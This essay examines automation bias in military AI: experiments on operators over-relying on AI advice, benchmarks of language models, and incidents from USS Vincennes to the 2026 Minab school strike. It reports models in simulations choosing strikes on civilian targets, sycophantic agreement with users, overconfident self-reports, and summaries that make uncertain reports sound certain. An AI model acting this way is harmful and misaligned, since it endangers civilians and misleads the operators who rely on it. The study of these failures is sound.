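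People liked the forced procedures less because they took more mental effort. A military that chose its software by asking users which version they preferred could therefore choose the one that misled them most. The procedures helped most among people who enjoy thinking hard.

Other experiments support having people decide before they see the AI's advice, but also show drawbacks. In Agudo and colleagues (2024), people assessing a defendant's guilt were more likely to agree with an incorrect AI assessment if they saw it before forming their own. Cabitza and colleagues (2023) found the same risk among doctors, but those who saw the advice first also became more accurate overall. Doctors who decided first sometimes held too firmly to their own answer, or came to trust the AI too much after it agreed with them.

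Whether to require a first decision therefore depends on how often the machine is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose the rule cuts acceptance of false messages from 40% to 20% but raises rejection of true ones from 5% to 8%. If 50 of every 1,000 messages are false, the rule prevents 10 false acceptances and causes about 28 false rejections. Even before counting the extra work, it is worthwhile only if accepting a false message does nearly three times as much harm as rejecting a true one. This will often be the case for messages about strikes, but seldom for routine stock returns.

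The procedure also needs time. Cao and colleagues (2023) had 40 people give a first answer before seeing the AI's, and limited the time for each stage. People moved closer to the AI's answer when they had less time to make the final decision, and trusted their own judgement more when they had more time to look beforehand. An artillery cell with 72 seconds for each recommendation would probably benefit much less from the procedure than a headquarters with ten minutes.

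The case for making people look for contrary evidence rests more on argument. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) proposes tools that slow operators down by prompting them to reflect or by presenting "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a conclusion. For a suspected command post, a good defeater might be that the only source is three weeks old. Presenting a specific reason like this is more promising than providing an empty box marked "reasons against", because a tired officer can fill the box with the same phrase every night.

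A record of a check does not prove that the operator understood what they saw. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, 11 people accepted the final false diagnosis, and five of them had opened all the data that contradicted it. A log would have recorded all five as fully compliant, but four of them seem to have looked at the data without really taking it in. A better procedure would require the operator to enter the fact that matters, such as the date of the latest image, before the software allows approval.

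### Whether long use erodes skill

All these checks depend on operators who can recognise a wrong answer when they look. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who both teach at the US Army's staff college, warn in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* that using the machine may weaken this ability. Following Aristotle, they argue that people acquire practical judgement by exercising it, so officers who repeatedly defer to software lose the habit of deliberation, even if the software improves their immediate decisions.

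The argument is plausible, but Ringquist and Thompson do not measure loss of skill. The nearest direct evidence comes from a study of misinformation, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), in which people judged items before, during and after getting help from an AI, in sessions spread over four weeks. They did much better with its help, but when they worked alone straight afterwards, their accuracy fell by 7.7 percentage points from one step to the next. Their accuracy at the start of each session fell by 3.5 points.

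The smaller figure better indicates lasting loss, because it was measured when people were rested and had not just used the AI. The researchers suggest that fatigue or short-term dependence explains part of the larger decline. Four weeks of judging misinformation is also a poor proxy for years of reading radar or aerial pictures.

There is better evidence that subject knowledge protects people from bad advice. Dikmen and Burns (2022) gave some students information about lending before they assessed loans, and those students relied less on the AI when it was wrong. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong AI advice cut radiologists' accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% in the least experienced group and from 82.3% to 45.5% in the most experienced. If long use eroded that knowledge, operators would become easier to mislead.

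The evidence against erosion is also weak. The Berlin students did not check significantly less as their session went on, but it lasted only about two hours. Losing a skill is arguably acceptable if the person and the machine together make fewer errors than the skilled person did alone, but only while the machine works. A unit under jamming needs the old skill at once, so the British rule on practising older methods makes sense even without proof that skills decline.

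### Changing the institution

In Kupfer and colleagues' hiring experiment, emphasising responsibility had no significant effect on how thoroughly people checked. Paying people for accuracy helped only a little in an experiment reported in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. The researchers deliberately used an AI that was usually wrong on the questions. Payment raised accuracy from 9% to 16%, still well below the 27% that people achieved without AI. Accountability may be necessary for other reasons, but these results give little support for commanders using it in place of time and training.

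An institution can change working conditions instead. Cao's results support giving people longer to decide. Kupfer's team found that people checked less when a dashboard combined everything into one score, although their decisions were no worse. A headquarters could also apply the decide-first rule to a team by having one analyst assess the raw image without seeing the machine's label.

Some institutions already have people whose job is to object. After the Iraq Inquiry criticised British groupthink, the Ministry of Defence issued a handbook in 2018 that encourages staff at every level to challenge plans. In 2022 it set up an office for "net assessment and challenge", which tests assumptions through wargames and teams that argue the other side. Such a team could also question machine recommendations. Its members, like operators, would need scoring on both error rates.

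### What a training requirement can justifiably contain

Few of these remedies have been tested in conditions like those of military work. In these studies, only explanations were tested on serving military personnel, in the Israeli experiments. Cao's team had participants decide first under a time limit, and the Berlin students practised with failures before working on several tasks at once. The French workshop was tested after two days. None of these experiments shows whether any remedy still reduces operators' errors after six months.

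A force can still justify requiring operators to practise with the actual system's failures. For Maven, this would include wrong labels, unmarked vehicles and stale entries, with feedback after each attempt. *Bias Vs. Bots* proposes training officers through a fictional operation with distorted information, and an exercise of that kind would suit this practice. A short general course is a reasonable introduction, but the certificate should depend on the operator's two error rates. Where a false message could kill people, the force can also require operators to record a first judgement before seeing the machine's, if the unit has time to do this properly. Regular work without the machine is a sensible precaution.

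The evidence does not support a fixed retraining interval, so forces should measure how long the effect of training lasts. They could train some randomly chosen units first, plant errors in the routine work of both trained and untrained units after a week, a month and six months, and then train the rest. If training cut the share of planted errors that operators accept from 20% to 10%, a test with about 200 operators in each group and one planted error per operator would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and Maven alone has far more users than such a test needs.

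## How often machine-produced reports and recommendations are wrong

To plant realistic errors in a test, an examiner has to know which mistakes the machines make and how often. Published tests give part of the answer. Most cover language models, which developers replace every few months, so a score may not hold for the model a headquarters installs next.

### Language models in military scenarios

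Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in 90 simulated air conflicts. In each run, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. Each country had three actions per turn, chosen from 30 options ranging from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Five of the 30 were strikes on purely civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp.

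Llama ordered at least one civilian strike in about two-thirds of its runs, GPT-4o in a third and Gemini in a sixth. These are shares of runs, not error rates. If every country used all its actions, a run contained 252 choices, and Llama's average of 3.47 civilian strikes per run was about 1.4% of them. Random choice would have produced about 42 civilian strikes per run. Even one deliberate attack on a refugee camp is a grave failure, but an operator reviewing these recommendations would rarely have seen such a strike.

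The models also got worse as the crisis went on. The average expected civilian casualties per strike on a civilian or dual-use target, such as a bridge or power station, rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall acknowledges that the menu may have encouraged aggression, since half of its options were strikes. The study also had no human players to compare the models with.

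A model can do well on a test of the rules and still make these choices. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 mostly older or smaller models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. GPT-4o tied for the best score, with 95.4% right, but it attacked civilian targets in a third of Drinkall's runs. A force that chose its software by this kind of exam would learn little about what the software recommends.

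Newer models do better on open questions, at least when the information is good. In *WARBENCH* (early 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues had nine models draft plans for 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law at 92.0% of the points where a legal constraint applied, GPT-5.4 Pro at 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85.0%. Three small models that can run on a laptop complied at only 31% to 38.5%, and one fell to 7.5% when the researchers compressed it further. A unit cut off from its network might have to use one of these small models.

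The scores for the best models are less exact than they look. The three AI judges that did the marking were also among the models tested. When checked against human experts on 27 scenarios, individual judges were wrong 7% to 15% of the time, about as often as the best models broke the law. A majority vote would not correct errors that the judges share.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 out of 1 for decision quality with full reports, 0.74 when 40% of the sentences were missing, and 0.48 when conflicting reports replaced 40% of the data. Li and colleagues found that models tended to pick one version and ignore the contradiction. An operator who sees only the resulting plan cannot tell that the reports disagreed.

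### Planning briefs

The most recent test is also the closest to staff work. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, October 2026) tested 20 models on writing the brief that a staff produces before it proposes any plan. The models worked from packets of ten to twelve invented planning documents. For the ten scenarios, planning experts had listed a total of 1,257 things that good briefs should contain or avoid. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of them right. Claude Opus 5 got 56% and GPT-6 Astra got 53%.

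At least 60% of the missed requirements were outright omissions, and under 2% involved a clearly incorrect or unsupported statement. In one case, the packet named seven governments that had offered help. The brief cited the right paragraph three times but referred to them only as "willing regional partners". Citations help an operator check what a brief contains, but following all of them here would not have shown that the names mattered.

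The briefs also presented doubtful reports as facts. In the section on known facts, the AI judge found the listed mistake 44% of the time. This figure is less reliable than the one for omissions because, in a sample of 42 verdicts on listed mistakes, the judge seems to have found the mistake about 19 times, while a majority of human planners found it only about 7 times. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute this gap to confusing wording, some of which they corrected before the main test.

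A 3,000-word limit explains some of the omissions, since GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4 both scored higher without it. No human planners wrote briefs for comparison, so nobody knows whether a tired staff would score above 62%. Three of the four authors work at Scale AI, which builds planning software for the Pentagon and has a commercial interest in how people measure it.

### Summaries and situation reports

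*On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Microsoft's Copilot "performed well" in informal trials of summarising a handbook and a mission report. An examiner cannot tell from such a general verdict which errors to plant in a test.

The best comparison of machine and human situation reports comes from disaster relief. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, had two DeepSeek models write reports on five disasters from social media posts, then compared 261 of these reports with 121 professional reports. On Cyclone Idai, one AI judge rated the best set of machine reports about as complete as the human reports (0.827 against 0.821), but three other judges scored the human reports higher. In the three disasters with the most data, the machine reports contained only 5% to 11% of the figures in official reports from the same day.

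Most of that gap arose because the source posts rarely contained the official figures, a problem that a better model could not have fixed. In all 12 comparisons, the machine reports also gave their date, issuing organisation and authority less often than the human ones did. This should be easier to fix, since ordinary software can stamp a date and an issuer on every report without relying on a language model to include them.

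A summary that omits caveats can change a decision. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, had a language model cut company filings to about 4% of their length. Caveats, comparisons and other context made up 25% of the facts in the originals but 9% in the summaries. Other models then judged whether each company's prospects were good, bad or neutral. Their verdict changed in 31.5% of cases when they read the summary instead of the original, compared with 7% when they reread the original. Putting the lost context back restored the original verdict in 37% of the changed cases, about twice as often as adding other facts. Human readers might react differently, but they also cannot consider caveats that the summary leaves out.

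### How a caveat disappears

A short summary has room for only a few facts, and a caveat looks unimportant on its own. "We could not check this" says nothing about the enemy. Removing it leaves a perfectly good sentence, so the reader sees no gap. The following example is invented:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Patrol report, Tuesday | A driver told us that lorries may have unloaded shells at the mill on Sunday. We have not been able to check. |
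| First summary, Wednesday | A local source reports that lorries unloaded shells at the mill. |
| Second summary, Thursday | The enemy is storing ammunition at the mill. |

Wednesday's version omits "may", the day of the delivery and the fact that nobody checked. Thursday's also omits the source, and it describes the delivery as a store that still exists. Each change looks small compared with the previous version, but the commander now has four-day-old hearsay presented as current fact, and a reviewer would have to go back to the patrol report to find this out.

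*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models make statements sound more certain when paraphrasing them. The models paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, and half of the sentences were chosen because they expressed doubt. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the sentences sound more certain after one rewrite and 40% after five. If each rewrite had carried an independent 20% risk, the figure after five would have been about 67%, so some sentences are probably much less prone to this change than others. Larger models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.7 made 17% of the sentences sound more certain after one rewrite, and GPT-5.4 did so for 16%.

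Instructing a model to preserve the level of certainty only partly works. When Belem and colleagues added this instruction to two others in a test on scientific findings, the models stopped favouring greater certainty but still changed the level of certainty in about 40% of sentences. In whole radiology reports the rate was 2% to 5% of sentences, although the researchers had not validated that measurement as thoroughly. If each sentence had an independent 3% chance of being changed, a ten-sentence report would have about a one in four chance of containing at least one change.

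Asking the model how sure it is does not solve the problem. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites work by Harsha and colleagues in which models reported about 94% confidence on average, regardless of the quality of their explanations. It also cites Jackson and colleagues, who found that models explain probabilities less often in more severe situations, when a commander most needs the explanation.

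### Speech and translation

The usual score for transcription, the word error rate, is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. It weights every error equally. Dropping "not" from "do not cross the bridge before six" counts as one error in seven words, and so does writing "bridges" for "bridge". A force should therefore also count how often a transcript changes an order, a number, a place or a time.

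Another risk is that summarising a transcript may remove the speaker's expressions of doubt. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that shortening transcripts of Japanese medical videos mainly removed conversational expressions of doubt. Such videos are very different from radio traffic, but a soldier on the radio is also more likely to say "looks like a tank, I think" than "assessed with low confidence".

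The rates for lost caveats were measured in English, so they suggest that translation may have the same problem but don't show how often it occurs. Belem and colleagues note that languages express doubt in different ways, so a translator can get every noun right and still present a rumour as a sighting. An examiner needs to test operators with errors planted in the language pair they actually use, including dialect and military slang.

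### When the machine agrees with its user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answer to the user's beliefs instead of the evidence. If an intelligence officer asks, "This looks like a supply depot, doesn't it?", the model may agree and list supporting features, all of which may really be in the image. The officer has no reason to look further, because people usually start checking when something surprises them.

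The harm comes from counting a model's agreement as a second opinion. Suppose the officer is 60% sure that the building is a depot. A colleague who judges such buildings correctly 80% of the time agrees, without knowing the officer's view. The officer can now be about 86% sure. But if a model would have agreed with either answer, the officer should still be only 60% sure after consulting it.

The officer can check for the problem by giving the model the same material in two separate sessions, suggesting a depot in one and a school in the other. If the answer matches the suggestion each time, it does not confirm anything. Asking without suggesting an answer is better still.

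### Maven's image recognition

The best-known accuracy figures for a military system in use are Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its rate fell below 30%. Air Force Times repeated these figures in its coverage of the 2026 war with Iran and gave no newer ones. The software has since changed a good deal, so the figures are out of date and don't show whether Maven's accuracy has improved or declined.

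Nor does a single percentage show whether Maven missed objects or gave them the wrong label, and operators need separate practice for each.

In 2021, an Air Force general said that an experimental targeting program had been right about 25% of the time in real conditions, although its own confidence estimate was 90%. The general attributed the errors to training on the wrong data.

### Whether to publish accuracy figures

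Shoker and Dorsey argue in *Testing the Limits* that states should have to prove before deployment that such systems can operate within the law, with independent audits and enough openness for public scrutiny. At present, outsiders often have to guess. Wood and colleagues admit to some "educated guesswork" because many details of military systems are classified, and CSIS relied partly on unpublished Palantir documents to describe Maven.

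Accuracy needs to be measured separately for each task and condition, because an average can hide a large drop like Maven's in bad weather. A language model's behavior can change as sharply. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2's median escalation score was 175 out of 1,000 without a deadline and 900 with one, so testing it only without a deadline would have made it look cautious.

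The military case for secrecy is also strong. An enemy who knows that recognition drops below 30% in poor visibility will move in fog. Results by vehicle type would show it which decoys to build and which vehicles to disguise. The director of a Ukrainian drone company told Air Force Times that automatic targeting already catches fewer than half of targets because of camouflage.

This justifies withholding detailed tables from the public, but not from the people who use the system. Operators need a machine's error rates to judge how much to rely on it, and auditors with security clearance could see them too. The public could get broader results, such as whether a system met a stated limit for each task, perhaps after a delay. The Pentagon releases some figures when they are favourable. Shoker and Dorsey cite its claim that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians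 by 97% in an Army exercise. Nobody has independently verified this figure, and it does not measure how often the faster answers were right.

### The error rate of a person with a machine

Even a perfect accuracy table would not give the error rate of an analyst using the system. As an illustration, Maven's 60% and the analysts' 84% can be treated as the shares of real targets each finds, ignoring false alarms. If an analyst searches the whole image and then adds what Maven found, the pair misses only the targets that both miss. If their misses are independent, that is 0.4 × 0.16, or about 6% of targets, so together they find about 94%.

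If the analyst looks only at Maven's marks and recognises 84% of the real targets among them, the pair finds about 50%, which is worse than either alone. A team with the same two test scores could therefore find nearly all the targets or only about half.

The result depends on how the team works, whether the same images are difficult for both the person and the machine, how much time is available, and the human tendency to accept wrong advice. Shoker and Dorsey therefore want tests of the whole arrangement, including the data, the screen, the operators, the chain of command and the pace of work. A force could start by giving the same images to two groups of similar analysts, one with the software and one without, working at the speed their headquarters expects in war.

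## Four incidents in which people misjudged machine-mediated information

Much of what the public knows about how operators and machines fail together in war comes from inquiries and press reports about disasters. The four cases involve a ship's combat system, an air defence missile, a list of suspected militants and a database of targets. The quality of the evidence varies considerably. Investigators of the oldest case had the ship's own data tapes, while the public account of the newest relies mostly on unnamed officials.

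### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar tracking with weapons control, had recorded its measurements on tape. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US military's inquiry, compared the tapes with the crew's recollections. According to the tapes, the aircraft climbed steadily, was flying at about 12,000 feet and 380 knots shortly before the launch, and sent only a civilian identification code. Several crew members believed it was an F-14 fighter that had sent a military code and was speeding up and descending towards them.

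The mistake seems to have started when an operator reported receiving a military code from the aircraft. Fogarty attributed this to equipment still set to the range of the airfield, where it picked up a military plane on the ground. After the crew heard "F-14", the sailor relaying tracking information began to call out falling altitudes, although the system was measuring rising ones. The inquiry called this "scenario fulfillment", which means unconsciously distorting data to fit what one already expects.

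The Vincennes incident was only partly a case of a crew rejecting correct data from a computer, though people often cite it as one. Captain Will Rogers, who gave the order to fire, relied on what the crew told him. The large screens in front of him did not show altitude, so to learn whether a plane was climbing, somebody had to read a number from a small display, wait, and read it again. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the system's data. But the military code also came from the ship's equipment. The crew trusted that code, which belonged to a different aircraft, and then misreported another reading without necessarily distrusting the machine.

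In a 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Kristen Dotterway explored another possible source of the false altitudes. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number during the flight, and the old number then went to a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who typed the old number would have got the correct altitude for the wrong plane. If that happened, the error owed more to the display and less to the crew's imagination than Fogarty believed.

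The crew did not compare two altitude readings, a check that would have taken a few seconds. They did try another check, by radio, but sent most of their warnings on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. They took its silence as a sign of hostility, although airline pilots who did not know that the warnings were for them would probably have been silent too.

The inquiry found no culpable conduct. Critics later pointed out that its public report did not reveal that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters. The Navy started a research programme on decisions under stress, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families.

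### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missiles destroyed two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The Patriot tracks and classifies objects from the ground, and its crew can let it fire automatically.

On 23 March 2003 a British Tornado was returning to Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew believed the missile was heading for them and had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado. The British board of inquiry found that the aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery also lacked one set of identification codes, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not easily ask another unit what it saw. The board thought the system would probably have reclassified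 the Tornado if the crew had waited.

The board also criticised the crew's training, which had covered generic threats but not the particular threats in Iraq or how to recognise a false alarm. The system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were also broad, because they had to fit many such weapons from around the world. A crew that knew only the drill therefore had little reason to doubt the system's label.

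On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers readied without meaning to authorise a launch, but the system was in automatic mode and fired. In his account, nobody checked the system's settings, and nobody had a final chance to judge whether it had identified the aircraft correctly.

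The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in a January 2005 report. It found that the system ran largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board wanted more operator control, better identification equipment and better links between units. It accepted that heavy automation might be necessary against a large missile attack, but Patriots faced only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

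Given those figures, crews needed to be sceptical of even a very accurate classifier. Suppose it mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in every 10,000 sorties. It would have produced about four false missile alerts alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alerts would have been wrong. Operators who had heard only that the machine was right 9,999 times in 10,000 would have trusted it far too much.

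### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system that Israel's army used in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said Lavender rated how likely people were to be militants and, at its peak, had marked about 37,000 Palestinians. Staff had checked several hundred of its choices by hand, found about 90% correct, and received approval to use the list widely.

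One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. Because the militant groups' fighters were men, this check could catch only women listed by mistake. It would miss a man who shared a militant's name or had been given a militant's old phone. If 10% of 37,000 names were wrong, the list contained about 3,700 errors. If one in twenty of those was a woman, the check would have caught at most 185 of the errors.

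The 90% figure is also uncertain because it depends on who counts as a militant. Some of Abraham's sources said that the system's training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run government, whom they did not consider fighters. A reviewer using the same loose definition would have scored such a label as correct. The list was not a count of strikes, so multiplying 37,000 by 10% would not give an estimate of how many people died because of mistaken labels.

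The army denied the account. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. According to the army, analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the legal definition and the army's own rules.

The two sides disagree partly about words, since software that combines sources and returns a score could fit both descriptions. Their disagreement about the review is more serious. Analysts were required to examine each target, but that doesn't prove they did. One officer's memory of 20 seconds also leaves open how long colleagues in other units took, and how much work somebody had done before the name reached that officer. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that officers could risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, which supports another part of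 what Abraham's sources said but doesn't confirm the length of the reviews. Only the approval logs could show whether analysts examined each target and how long they took.

### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The staff had heard that Tehran was being bombed and had phoned parents to collect their children early, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Some parents were at the school when it collapsed.

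Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. The best-documented count comes from Airwars, a London group that records civilian deaths in war. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026) lists 157 identified victims, 123 of them children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. According to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026), Minab's prosecutor counted 156. Iranian officials told The New York Times (2026) that at least 175 people had died.

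CNN reports the highest figure, 168 children and 14 adults, and attributes it to Iranian state media. The Associated Press gives the state media's figure as 168 in total, so CNN's figure may include the adults twice. The widely repeated claim that 168 schoolgirls died is wrong by any of these counts, because the dead included boys, teachers and parents.

The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, told Congress in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). President Trump has at various times blamed Iran, said that "mistakes are made", and said he did not think it was the United States.

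### The outdated record and the 2019 note

The school building was once part of a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite pictures from 2013 show the building and the base as a single compound. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, by Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore for CNN, reports that by 2016 a fence separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance. The New York Times found that the nearby watchtowers were gone and the walls were now blue and pink. In a picture from December 2025, dozens of people appear to be playing in the courtyard.

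The American target record still described a military site, although accounts differ on what kind. One person told the Washington Post (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, 2026) that the record called the building a factory. Another said that an arms depot in the same area was on the target list, and did not know whether the school was hit by mistake or because planners thought it was the depot. Each entry in the database has an agency responsible for keeping it up to date. Another source told the Post that the agency responsible for this entry was probably either CENTCOM's intelligence staff or the Defense Intelligence Agency. When people familiar with the process can't say which office maintains an entry, each office can easily assume that the other is doing it.

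In 2019 an analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a report by the Los Angeles Times, adds that the building came up for review several times afterwards and that nobody updated the record. An unnamed official told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before, but that other staffs and agencies did not learn of it. The two accounts support each other but are not conclusive, because the Los Angeles Times and the Associated Press may have spoken to the same people.

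The official database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and Congress's audit office had pointed out problems with the system in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. The analyst's work could therefore be correct and still have no effect on which targets were chosen.

Outdated imagery, the usual explanation, explains less of the error than it seems to. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the pictures used for the strike were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. But the fence was up by 2016, and pictures from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), which relays a Chinese state television report on the American findings. If both dates are right, even the old pictures showed signs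 of a school, and the people who used them either missed the signs or were not looking for any. Alternatively, somebody may have confused the age of the pictures with the age of the analyst's note.

### The warnings and the reviews

The people approving targets also had general warnings that their information was old. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence. Senior commanders bypassed the alerts. Two sources told Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that the commanders did this for "expediency", because they were rushing to provide targets for the start of the war.

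No warning described in these accounts identified the building as a school. The alerts seem to have been about the age of the intelligence, and many other targets may have had the same alerts. If 600 of 1,000 targets had them, and three of those 600 were no longer military, an officer who investigated alerts at random would find a real problem only once in 200 attempts on average, and would soon be tempted to click past the rest. This makes the decision easier to understand, but it was still not a good one, because the consequences of missing one of the three were so serious.

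Several later reviews could have caught the error. The base was a deliberate target, one that planners choose in advance. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that human reviewers would normally look at such a target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and could ask for software to compare old and new pictures if something looked odd. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison. Commanders can also use an optional procedure to check the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip this procedure on the first day of a campaign, but it is not publicly known whether CENTCOM started it.

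Wes Bryant, a former targeting adviser at the Pentagon, told The Intercept (2026) that working with outdated imagery is common and that an initial picture is only the start of the process. On this view, the old record was an ordinary problem, and the failure was that nobody took the usual steps to correct for it. The reviewer needed a source independent of the record, such as a recent photograph or a public map. Albergotti notes that Reuters found the school by scanning Iranian business listings.

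The rule for when to check a message can be used to estimate how little work this would have taken. Suppose that one listed building in 1,000 is really a school or clinic, and that ten minutes with a fresh picture and a map would expose 80% of these errors. Checking 1,000 buildings would take about 167 hours and prevent 0.8 mistaken strikes on average, so each prevented strike would take roughly 208 hours, or five weeks of one analyst's time. If only one building in 10,000 were wrong, each would take about a year, which is still very little work to save more than 150 lives.

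American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. On the same assumptions, about 21 analysts could have checked that day's list in one eight-hour shift. The Washington Post reports that planners had added hundreds of locations in the preceding weeks, and that the volume of data may have overwhelmed the intelligence staff. But checking could have started before the morning of the attack, since part of the list already existed and this building had been a school for years. Commanders could also have struck the checked targets first and left the others for the second day.

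### Cuts to civilian protection

The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams helped commanders plan strikes and make sure that targets were military, according to Michigan Public (2026), and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut them by 90%. Bloomberg published an investigation of the strike in September 2026. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a summary of that investigation in a newsletter openly hostile to the administration, reports that CENTCOM's own team had shrunk from ten people to one and that no civilian-harm specialist looked at the Minab site before the strike.

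On the assumptions above, a team of ten could have checked 1,000 buildings with about 17 hours of work each, while one person would have needed four weeks. The cuts plausibly removed a real chance of catching the error, although nobody knows whether the full team would have reached this building or recognised what it was.

The cuts do not explain the false entry, which was already out of date in 2019, before the Pentagon created its main civilian-protection office in late 2022. Bryant, who joined that office in 2024, told the Associated Press that staff knew even then that the military's list of protected sites was out of date. The office was updating the list when the cuts stopped the work. Bryant has an obvious interest in defending the office, but his statement that staff knew about the problem is easier to believe because it does not flatter the office.

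### The disputed role of AI

Early reports attributed the mistake to people and old data. In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had considered whether AI was responsible, but that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made such an error because it can take in far more information than human analysts. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that the site was probably already on a target list, since the United States had planned for war with Iran for decades.

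The same Washington Post report said the Maven Smart System had suggested targets for the campaign, supplied their coordinates and ranked them. These accounts are compatible, because a wrong entry can predate Maven and still reach a commander through it. Reports differ on the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model that worked with Maven. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times says that Claude does not create targets directly but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

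Bloomberg reported in September that, according to officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review, overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence and old images. According to EconoTimes' summary, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, Maven included it among the places it recommended attacking on the first day, and some CENTCOM staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The software had also cut the work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes.

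According to 凤凰网, some of the staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about potential targets. Palantir replied that it was "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If both statements are true, those staff took the absence of a warning as evidence that somebody had checked the record, although Palantir did not consider that check one of Maven's functions. Relying on a missing warning in this way is the less visible form of automation bias. A competence test could ask operators what their system does not check.

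CNN reported that the platform warned people and that senior commanders ignored it, but Bloomberg reported that some staff expected a warning that did not come. The two accounts may describe different software and different people, since a database can hold an alert that never appears on a Maven user's screen. If so, the warning was lost in much the same way as the analyst's note. If the alerts did appear in Maven, the staff's excuse is much weaker. None of the published accounts establishes which happened, and the answer matters a great deal for deciding whether training, software or command was most at fault.

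The headline that the Pentagon "blames AI" is overstated. The officials listed AI as one of several causes, and they were speaking about a review that the Pentagon has not published. As EconoTimes points out, Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of CENTCOM, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He may well be right, but that person may not have been given any reason to doubt the target.

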